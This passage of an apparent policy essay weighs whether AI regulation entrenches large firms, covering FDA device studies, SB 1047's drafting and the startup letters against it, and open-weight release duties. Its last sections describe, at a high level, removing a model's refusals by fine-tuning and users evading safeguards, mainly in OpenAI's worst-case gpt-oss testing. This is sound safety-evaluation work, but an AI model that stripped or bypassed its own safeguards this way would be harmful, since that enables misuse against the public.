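This is good evidence for the entrenchment argument, because the lighter rules brought in the kind of small, inexperienced firms that approval is supposed to keep out. But twelve device types is a small sample, and the FDA chose them because it thought it could safely relax their rules. Rogers says his estimates apply to established, lower-risk devices within each class, so they don't show how many companies would enter if the FDA stopped reviewing a new kind of heart implant.

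The effect on safety depended on which rules the FDA relaxed. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths, though his preferred comparison suggested a rise in hospitalisations. When devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent. He thinks this is because manufacturers became more exposed to lawsuits. In Class II, they could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed the FDA's rules. Losing that defence in Class I gave them more reason to prevent injuries.

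This partly supports a16z's view that the law can punish harm after it happens instead of controlling development. But the improvement came mostly from large companies. A small company has few assets to lose and can go bankrupt before it pays its victims, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, which would restore part of the cost that deregulation had removed.

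The results also depend on how old the technology is. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II stops making it less safe once the type has been around for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. By then doctors and manufacturers know how the devices fail, but nobody can yet claim to know how frontier models fail.

### Which employers carry the most

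Among American employers, the smallest firms don't carry the heaviest compliance burden, even though a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) used data on what people's jobs involve to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with rules. The average for 2002 to 2014 was between 1.34 and 3.33 per cent, which came to as much as $239 billion in 2014.

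In the published version of the paper, Trebbi and Zhang found that the share rises with firm size and then falls. Firms with around 500 employees spend a share about 47 per cent greater than the smallest firms do and 18 per cent greater than the largest do. The largest firms' share is therefore about 25 per cent greater than that of the smallest.

This counts against the idea that every rule burdens the smallest firms most. One likely reason is that rules often exempt small firms or that officials rarely enforce the rules against them. The fall from 147 to 125 still suggests that the largest firms have an advantage over firms approaching their size. A startup trying to become the sixth company at the frontier would have to grow through the middle of this size range, so the finding fits Perault's concern about future competitors better than a concern about two-person startups.

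The study covers only wages, so it leaves out what firms pay outside lawyers and accountants, as its authors acknowledge in a summary for the Cato Institute. They cite surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but a company too small to employ a lawyer probably relies on them more. The data also can't include firms that never opened because of a rule. If regulation had kept out the small firms that would have faced the highest costs, the remaining ones would look lightly burdened.

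### Approval as a certificate of quality

Approval can also help an entrant. Customers often can't tell whether an unknown company's product works, so they buy from a company they know. If the newcomer's product passes an official test, it can compete without first spending years building a reputation. Rogers cites a 2010 paper by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues for the view that review encourages entry by building demand in this way.

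*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, by Grennan and Town, compares the medical device market in Europe with the one in the United States, where testing requirements are stricter. Testing reduced buyers' uncertainty, but it also made entry slower and more expensive. In their model, American policy came close to maximizing the total benefit to buyers and sellers, and Europe would have gained from more testing. This is a serious objection to the assumption that less review is always better. But the result concerns the total benefit, so it doesn't show that small entrants were better off.

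If websites dropped small vendors under GDPR because they couldn't judge whose data practices were safe, a certificate might have helped those vendors. For frontier AI, the benefit of a certificate depends on what the government tests. A hospital choosing an AI supplier would want to know whether the model gives accurate answers and keeps patients' records private. Most of the proposed tests instead measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. A pass would reassure the public, but the hospital would learn little from it about whether to buy.

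### Exemptions and staying small

Exempting small companies from approval can give them an advantage, since a startup can release a product while its larger rival waits. The rule then works against entrenchment, at least until the startup outgrows the exemption.

A revenue threshold can discourage growth because one more sale can trigger the whole cost of compliance. Suppose a law applies to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and a company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar as profit. If compliance costs $5 million a year, the company needs $25 million in extra revenue to cover it. So only companies that expect to reach between $500 million and $525 million have a reason to stop growing, and there can't be many companies in that range.

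If the company must also wait six months for approval each year, at $10 million a month, crossing the threshold costs $65 million a year, and the company needs $325 million in extra revenue to break even. Any company that expects less than $825 million in revenue would do better to stay below the threshold. These figures are invented, but they show that a threshold should affect few companies if it triggers only a reporting duty, and could hold back many more if it also triggers a slow approval.

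Such a company could instead sell itself to a developer that already complies. The market would then become more concentrated even though the law had exempted every small firm in it. The startup's investors would still get paid, so on this point their interests differ from those of anyone who wants more competitors.

A developer of any size can avoid a computing threshold by training a model just below it. The model loses some capability, which may be what the lawmakers intended. Companies also avoid rules by changing the product. In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, one chief executive said other startups had advised avoiding heavily regulated routes as much as possible. Some interviewees thought the uncertainty drove out cautious pharmaceutical companies and left more of the market to startups, many of which launched products without contacting a regulator first.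 Unclear rules seem to have helped small firms here, but in a way that would concern a regulator.

### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

GDPR is a fair comparison for the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023, which also had no size threshold. It is a poor comparison for later bills that exempt all but the largest developers, because new companies lost the most investment under GDPR and those bills would not apply to them. The shift towards Google and Facebook is also less likely to recur. Under GDPR, a website is responsible for the data its vendors collect, which gives it a reason to choose established vendors, whereas frontier bills put most duties on the developer and few on its customers.

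Device approval is more relevant to proposals that would let officials hold up a release. Rogers's results suggest that approval would deter some startups from trying to build frontier models, and Stern's suggest that unpublished criteria would make that worse. An AI agency could reduce the problem by telling developers in advance what evidence it wants. But it would have to rewrite its guidance often, because AI models change much faster than medical devices.

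But Stern's finding about pioneers is also evidence against the entrenchment argument. The first company to seek approval for a new type of medical device waits longest, and later applicants benefit from the precedent. In AI, incumbents are usually the first to reach a new level of capability. If an AI agency behaved like the FDA, OpenAI or Google would spend the extra months learning what it required, and a startup that later submitted a similar model would get a quicker answer.

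The startup might still be worse off, because AI models go out of date quickly. Stern calculated that the 7.2-month delay used up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneering device has the market to itself, which implies a period of roughly three to four years. If competitors took a year to match a new AI model, the same delay would use up 60 per cent of its lead. A startup waiting to release its first model would also have no earlier one to sell during the delay.

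## California's SB 1047 and the startup letters of 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models, but would not have required them to get a licence. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Unlike the 2023 federal framework, later versions of the bill had a threshold meant to exempt startups, so it shows how much of the startups' case still applies after lawmakers try to address it.

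SB 1047 became the main test of the startup case. It placed duties on building models, before anyone had misused them, and a16z opposes such duties on principle. The bill also had a real chance of becoming law. Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate passed it 32–1 in May.

Both sides argued in writing about particular clauses, so readers can check their claims against the bill's text. But LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions between February and September, and some complaints that were fair in March were out of date by the time the startups made them.

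### What developers would have had to do

The 20 March version of the bill applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model that could reasonably be expected to do as well on common benchmarks, regardless of its cost. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to create a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

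The developer made this determination itself, certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that could not make the determination needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan. It also could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

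By June, Wiener had narrowed the bill considerably. A "covered model" now had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing power, and models that merely performed as well were no longer included, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The 20 June version also replaced the safety determination with a requirement that every developer of a covered model write a safety plan before training and assess the model's dangers before release. The plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If such a risk remained after training, the developer could not release the model.

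One clause in the June text came close to pre-approval. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate before each release from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division. The certificate would have confirmed that the developer had followed the law, not that the model was safe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed this requirement but also denied that the bill created a "licensing regime". The analysis was right about licensing, but it made the bill sound milder than it was. The final version replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, which could not delay a release.

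The state attorney general would have enforced the law by suing. In the June text, the penalty was up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labour, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have ordered the developer to shut the model down or delete it.

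### Four letters in seven weeks

Y Combinator's letter came out on 21 June. More than 140 AI startup founders signed it, according to Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024). Luther Lowe, YC's head of public policy, called it "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California" and said it had come together in less than 48 hours (Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024)). The legislature had published the amended bill only the day before, so many founders probably signed the letter without having read the new text.

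Senator Wiener (2024) replied to both investors on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He said that they had misdescribed the bill and that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving it, although he had first asked YC for its views in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August in a reply signed by its chief legal officer, which addressed his points one by one and cited the bill by section. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the firm had by then also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

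Engine and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the investors' trade body, each wrote a letter on 6 August. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) opens with a sentence almost identical to one in a coalition letter that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, had posted in June. So the number of letters overstates how many groups had examined the bill independently.

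### Whether the bill applied to startups

Wiener's main answer was that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, which meant "only large labs, not startups".

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's $100 million threshold largely meaningless, arguing that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it. It cited startups that had raised well over $100 million, including several it had invested in. But the bill counted the computing cost of training a single model, not the money a company had raised. A startup that raised $150 million and spent it on salaries, servers for its customers and five training runs of $15 million each would stay well below the threshold.

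The firm also said that advancing technology would bring many startups under the bill. It compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. This is a good objection to a threshold based only on computing power, such as the one in the March text, but it does not work against the June text, because cheaper computing does not raise the cost of a model.

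Suppose a startup called Alder can buy 10^18 operations for a dollar, so that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. It spends $20 million to train its first model with 2 × 10^25 operations. Under the March text, Alder would have had duties if the model performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, which becomes more likely as engineers learn to train more efficiently. It would have had no duties under the June text or any later version. If the price of computing then fell by 90%, Alder could use 2 × 10^26 operations for the same $20 million, and the bill still would not apply.

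Alder keeps growing and plans a $100 million training run in 2026. The bill would not have applied to that run either, because it covered only runs costing more than $100 million, a threshold that was to rise with inflation from 2026. Suppose the run ends up costing $110 million, which is above the adjusted threshold. If training starts on 1 March and Alder releases the model on 1 September, the final text (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024)) would have required the following.

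- Before 1 March, Alder protects the model against theft, builds a way to shut it down, writes its safety plan and puts senior staff in charge of following it. It also publishes the plan, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.
- Before 1 September, it assesses whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keeps records of its tests that would let an outsider repeat them, and adds safeguards.
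- By 1 October, it sends the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.
- Each year, it hires an outside auditor, reviews its procedures and sends a new statement.
- If there is a serious safety incident, such as theft of the model, it reports it within 72 hours.

So Alder's duties would have begun before its first large training run, not when it released its first product, but it would never have had to wait for an official's answer. That matters for the entrenchment argument because, in the earlier model of market entry, waiting did more damage than the fixed cost of compliance.

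Andreessen Horowitz had a better point about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. In the summer of 2024 the bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. Wiener mentioned this rule once in his letter, but elsewhere he wrote as if only the $100 million threshold mattered. A startup could have come under the bill by spending much less than that, and the amount needed would have fallen every year as computing became cheaper. The August amendments added a minimum cost of $10 million, which reduced the problem but did not remove it, as the table shows. The last two rows assume that computing has become cheaper.

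| Alder's project | Would the bill apply in July? | Would the final version apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model for $20 million, with 2 × 10^25 operations | No | No |
| Trains a new model for $110 million, with 1.1 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tunes a covered model for $20 million, with 4 × 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tunes a covered model for $9 million, with 3 × 10^25 operations | Yes | No |

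The firm then undermined this point by misapplying the rule. It wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, and named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. But those models had been trained from scratch, and the fine-tuning rule applied only to someone who started from a covered model. Wiener said that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations.

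It was also wrong to say that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill's duties fell on developers, and it defined a developer as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above the threshold. A healthcare startup that adjusted someone else's model for a few thousand dollars was not a developer. (The modified copy remained partly the original developer's responsibility, which matters a good deal for open weights.)

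After 2026 a state agency could have changed the bill's computing thresholds, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that nothing in the bill would stop the agency from covering more startups. The $100 million minimum training cost would have prevented this for new models, because only the legislature could change it, but fine-tuning had no such minimum until August.

The claim about coverage was therefore true of the March text, at least for a startup whose cheap model performed very well. By the time YC and a16z wrote, it was true only for a startup that spent more than $100 million on a model or did a great deal of fine-tuning, which very few did. Imbue, an AI company, described itself as one of the few that might later build a covered model, and *Support for SB 1047* quotes its letter in favour of the bill.

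### The jail claim

The most alarming sentence in YC's letter falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024).

YC's claim did have a basis in the bill's text. Each year a senior officer had to certify the developer's compliance under penalty of perjury, and the certificate had to describe what critical harms the model might cause and how the safety plan might fail to prevent them. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. If Alder's tests found nothing alarming and criminals later used the model to attack a power station, the officer would have been mistaken, not guilty of perjury. It would have been perjury to hide test results showing that the model was good at such attacks by swearing that the tests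 had not shown this. Wiener made the same distinction and called the claim "a scare tactic".

Even the March text did not justify the claim, although it came closer. It required developers to certify, before training, that they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, which is hard to know about a model that doesn't exist yet. But a developer that made a good-faith error still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

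Andreessen Horowitz made a different argument from YC's. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but argued that the clause would frighten honest people. Officers would have to swear to judgements about the size and likelihood of harms, and might worry about prosecution if they left one out. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates too long to be useful. Large companies already have lawyers on staff, whereas startups would have to pay outside ones. An article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, likewise suggested that developers would hire experts partly to show that they had not meant to lie.

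This argument is more reasonable, but it is about legal fees and anxiety rather than prison. It also applied only to companies with a covered model. A lawyer's annual review of one document would have been a small expense for a company that had just spent $110 million on computing.

Wiener described the civil liability too narrowly. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs". Under the June text, an imminent threat to public safety was enough for a court order. A co-sponsor's lawyer later acknowledged that it was the August amendments that limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Before those amendments, the bill would have allowed a large fine for a violation that hurt nobody.

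His argument that people could already sue developers of any size under ordinary negligence law was stronger. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and their users usually rule out such claims for purely financial losses. That is true for dissatisfied customers, but someone injured in an attack on a hospital has signed no contract with the developer of the model the attackers used.

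### How vague the bill was

YC argued that the courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm or the recommendations on a social network. The bill did define artificial intelligence very broadly, to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. But its duties applied only to systems that also passed the computing and cost thresholds, so the courts could not sensibly have applied it to ordinary software. Andreessen Horowitz's argument in August had the same weakness. It repeated YC's complaint and objected that the bill did not define words such as "outputs" and "environments".

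SB 1047 required a developer's safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and the only guidance was that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Andreessen Horowitz rightly said this left developers guessing. AI had no agreed safety tests like those for bridges or aircraft, so a startup could not look up what was enough. Stern found that unpublished criteria slowed medical device applicants, and learning what the law required from a court case years later would be even slower.

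In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law. It told courts to consider, among other things, how well a developer's safety plan compared with those of other developers of "comparably powerful models".

That comparison made the standard clearer but created a different difficulty for a startup. The other developers of models as powerful as Alder's would mostly be companies like OpenAI and Google, with much larger safety teams, so Alder might look careless beside them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, raised a related worry in a comment on an *Open Letter* asking the governor for a veto. He expected developers to copy one another's safety practices to avoid lawsuits instead of trying anything better. Under the bill, the comparison was relevant but not conclusive, which softens both concerns.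 Still, the comparison is a more plausible cause of entrenchment than the perjury clause. The summer's letters could not have raised it because it was not yet in the bill.

### Whether companies would leave

YC argued that companies outside California would be "free from this burden" and that this would create a massive incentive to leave. Wiener called this false, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, as the state's privacy law does. A company that moved its head office to Texas would still be covered if it kept doing business with Californian customers.

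Andreessen Horowitz then pointed out that nothing in the bill tied its duties to doing business in California, and courts generally presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. The firm was right about the wording, since the final version still defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, without mentioning where. But its conclusion that companies could escape the bill by leaving the state is less certain, because a court might well have applied the ban on unsafe releases to a model offered to Californians. That conclusion was also in tension with the firm's argument that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it was unconstitutional.

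The firm's economic evidence was weak. It cited California's rank of ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose, but all of this happened before the bill was introduced. The firm also noted that Apple and Meta had recently withheld some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Companies could have withheld products from California too, but the European example doesn't show that they would have moved their engineers.

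At least one company said it was leaving California. Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, wrote in the open letter that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of the state. YC was probably wrong about the law, and its prediction about migration was never tested because the bill never took effect.

### Harm to startups that the bill exempted

Engine (2024) argued mainly that the bill could harm startups indirectly. It quoted the official description that the bill would at first reach only "a very small handful" of developers, but said this overlooked the startups that build on those developers' models. If the bill discouraged those developers, startups would have fewer models to choose from and would pay more for them. They would lose most if developers stopped publishing open weights.

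The bill's thresholds don't rebut this argument, because it applies even if most startups are exempt. The severity of the harm would have depended on how many developers the bill deterred. As with a licence, compliance costs would have stopped only developers with thin margins. Legal risk could have mattered more, particularly for developers planning to publish model weights.

Parts of Engine's letter were out of date. Engine wrote that the bill required "a safety determination at the outset, before model training", and that certifying an untrained model as safe would be guesswork. That was a fair criticism of the March text, but the legislature had dropped the determination in June. Part of the problem remained until August, because developers still had to describe, before training a model, the tests that would give reasonable assurance about it.

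Engine also objected that regulators could change the threshold. They might raise it to keep up with the frontier as computing got cheaper, or lower it and impose duties on more companies. Engine thought either change would show that the number was arbitrary. Lowering the threshold would be a real risk for startups, but raising it would help them. Engine did welcome the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, because the cost of computing is one of the main barriers to building a model.

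The large companies' conduct doesn't fit the theory that incumbents use such laws to keep startups out. Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers long letters about the bill, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) counted the technology giants among its vocal opponents. Microsoft had asked for a federal licence the year before, but a company can consistently want one national rule and oppose fifty state ones. Still, the companies' opposition makes it hard to believe the comment that Shivani Mitra, the chief executive of Nous Research, made in the open letter, that SB 1047 was an attempt at regulatory capture "by powerful monopolies".

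### The August amendments and the veto

On 15 August Wiener accepted many of the changes that opponents wanted. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury, although lying in an official filing remained illegal under existing law. They also eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Developers had to record specific tests before release instead of before training. The amendments also clarified that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled. Andreessen Horowitz had read the July wording correctly on this point.

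The amendments met most of the firm's objections to particular clauses but did not end the opposition. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had objected to the bill earlier, said the changes added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". On 12 September the NVCA (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Several people from a16z signed the open letter urging a veto, as did founders and academics such as Yann LeCun.

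A group that still opposes a bill after winning most of its amendments may have had a different objection all along. In this case, Andreessen Horowitz had openly stated that objection, writing that regulating developers, instead of the sale or use of their products, crossed a line that American technology law had never crossed. Better drafting could not have resolved this objection, and the bill's supporters could not have conceded it without giving up the bill. The startups' letters would have been more useful to legislators if they had opened with this disagreement and left out the prospect of prison.

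Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) says his concern was which models the bill covered. In his veto message he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom partly agreed with the startups, since a law based on the setting where a model is used would be closer to a16z's principle of regulating use. But his first objection was that the bill exempted small models, while the startups had complained that it might apply to small developers. He objected in part to the $100 million threshold, which Wiener had added to reassure startups. A law that fully followed Newsom's reasoning could have put duties on a startup with a $20 million model, which SB 1047 would have exempted.

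After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, according to Senator Wiener's office. Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, the next year.

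## Whether an open-weight model can meet a release requirement

Startups exempt from a law like SB 1047 may use open-weight models published by the large developers it covers. Andreessen Horowitz and its allies argue that some release requirements would end open publication by those developers, because a company that has published its weights cannot meet the requirements, however much it spends.

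### What a developer gives up by publishing

Suppose Alder, the startup with the $110 million model, publishes its weights on 1 September instead of selling access. In October someone trains a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests and shares it online. In November Alder learns that the altered copy gives useful help with attacks on power stations.

If Alder had kept the weights to itself, it could have cut off the attacker. Now it can only delete the weights from the website where it posted them. People who have already downloaded them can go on sharing them, as the federal telecommunications agency, NTIA, explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The developer Mistral AI released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Alder also can't see how people use their copies.

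NTIA notes that users can get around a hosted model's safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, or by fine-tuning the model through the developer's own service. A hosted model's developer can respond when it notices this, but Alder can't. So whether Alder can comply with a law depends on when the law requires it to act.

| Requirement | Can Alder comply if it publishes the weights? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes |
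| Test the model before release | Yes, although a useful test has to include altered copies |
| Submit the model to a government laboratory | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Only those it hears about |
| Monitor use after release | Not on other people's computers |
| Shut down every copy | No |
| Withdraw the model if an agency revokes its approval | No |
| Show that nobody could turn the model into something dangerous | Only if the model is too weak to be dangerous after alteration |

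The objection therefore holds for recall and continued monitoring, but not for safety plans and pre-release tests. Most of the dispute is about the last row. An official who approves an open release can't correct a mistake later, which is a reason to ask for more evidence than for a hosted model of the same ability.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

SB 1047 began with a shutdown duty that an open-weight developer could not have met. The version that the California Legislature published on 8 April 2024 required developers, before they began training, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the possession of "a person". The text did not specify which person, and if "a person" meant anyone, Alder would have had to be able to stop its model on every computer in the world.

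But a developer that made the bill's "positive safety determination" was also exempt from this duty, if it had accounted for the capabilities outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning the model. So even the April text would have let Alder publish a model that was clearly too weak to be dangerous.

By early June the duty covered only computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models offered under a standard licence that nobody negotiates, the kind developers normally use to publish weights. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this exclusion was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

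The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition later that month. A full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". In its official analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Developers could instead build the switch into the hardware that ran the model.

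Andreessen Horowitz replied in August that the phrase "controlled by a developer" limited the duty only for derivatives, so the duty still covered the original model no matter who controlled it. The firm read the sentence correctly, but the same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a court could well have exempted downloaded copies. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, much as they exploit a deliberate weakness in encryption. That worry is reasonable for a switch hidden in the weights, but a company that runs its own model can comply by being able to turn off its servers.

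In late August the California Legislature removed the doubt by limiting the duty to "a covered model controlled by a developer". Alder could then have published its weights and still complied, as long as it could stop its training run and switch off its own copies. But this also meant the duty did not cover the copies a criminal would be most likely to use.

The final text offered one indirect way to reach them. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to be able to shut down the machines that customer used to train or run models. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so a government has some power over a very large open model even after its release. That power doesn't extend to data centres in other countries or to people who own enough computers to run the model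 themselves.

### Who answers for a modified copy

The rules on modified copies were harder to reconcile with open weights. The June text banned releasing a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning took up to 3 × 10^25 operations. At the prices in the earlier example, Alder would have been responsible for anything a stranger could make from its model with $30 million of computing.

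The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that developers could do this. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as many. The bill made the original developer responsible until someone else had done nearly a third as much computing as the original training. The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027, which would not have helped a developer who wanted to publish before then.

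The August amendments softened the rule to require reasonable care and narrowed the kinds of harm that counted. A developer was not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. Alder therefore could not have relied on this exception by showing that a rival's covered model already provided the same dangerous information.

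The final definition of a derivative also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and had cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 was not a derivative, although cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way to remove a model's safeguards. Alder would still have had to consider such copies, because another clause required its tests to assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever the cost.

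So the final bill would still have treated open and closed models differently once they became dangerous enough. If a model could give real help with a biological weapon, a company that hosted it could argue that its filters and account bans kept the risk reasonable, but a company that published the weights could not make that argument. Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill favoured closed models, though it relied mainly on a weaker argument. It said the state might issue guidelines for open-source developers, and that courts often use such guidelines to judge what is reasonable even when they aren't legally binding. At that level of capability, publishing the weights is riskier than hosting the model, so the difference in treatment would not have been unfair.

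### Why startups want open weights

Startups value open weights because nobody can take them back, which is also why officials worry about them. A startup that rents a model depends on the owner's prices and terms, and the owner may decide to compete with it. Y Combinator's example of Beeper, the messaging company that Apple shut out, shows the risk of building on a larger firm's system. A startup with its own copy of the weights can choose where to run them and alter them to suit its product. It can also keep its customers' data away from the model's developer, which NTIA says can matter in healthcare and finance.

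Andreessen Horowitz told Senator Wiener that many startups rely on open models because they are cheaper and easier to get, and that a startup renting a covered model could suddenly lose access if the attorney general had the developer shut the model down. Engine had warned of higher prices. The AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development, backed a veto of SB 1047 partly because it expected the bill to limit startups' access to advanced models and increase their "reliance on proprietary systems".

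These groups have their own interests in open models. Andreessen Horowitz described itself in the same letter as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, whose founding members included Oracle, Sony and AMD as well as smaller companies. Meta, Google and Microsoft have all published weights, though not always those of their best models. This makes it hard to present the dispute as small companies against large ones, as Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, did in an opinion article for The Information. He blamed Big Tech for attempts to restrict open-source development.

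The possible loss to startups is also limited to the next generation of large open models. Startups would keep the open models they already have, and a threshold like SB 1047's would exempt smaller new ones. But a startup without the new large models could fall behind competitors that can afford to rent the best closed ones.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, three days before Andreessen Horowitz's letter. President Biden had ordered the report in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) stressed that open weights make AI tools more widely available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits. It advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of models available at the time.

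The agency based this view on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what closed models and other technology already pose. It found too little evidence to either justify restrictions or rule them out permanently. It also warned that restrictions could slow safety research and push investment abroad.

That partly supports the position startup groups took in 2024. But NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should undergo testing before their developers published the weights. It wanted officials to keep the option of restricting access, or requiring a licence before release, if the evidence changed.

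Waiting for evidence is risky when nobody can undo a release. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a dangerous capability might appear only after a developer had created or released a model that had it. It proposed using closed models as a warning. When a leading closed model gains a capability, the government has until open models catch up to decide what to do, a period the agency called the "policymaking runway".

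The advice is sound only if open models take long enough to catch up. NTIA's report came nine months after the president's order. If open models caught up in four months, a study of that length would end five months after anyone could download the capability. To act in time, an agency would need its tests, staff and legal powers ready in advance. The report admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Following its advice would therefore mean building much of what pre-approval would need, even if officials never used it to stop a release.

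### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, OpenAI put the larger one through the kind of test that an agency might require. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers usually test how often the released version refuses dangerous requests, whereas a determined attacker would alter the model first. The OpenAI team therefore altered the model as an attacker would, then tested it.

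They first trained the model with rewards for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. Then they used further training and tools such as a web browser to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could not train such a model from scratch.

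OpenAI checked whether the altered model reached the level the company calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

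According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

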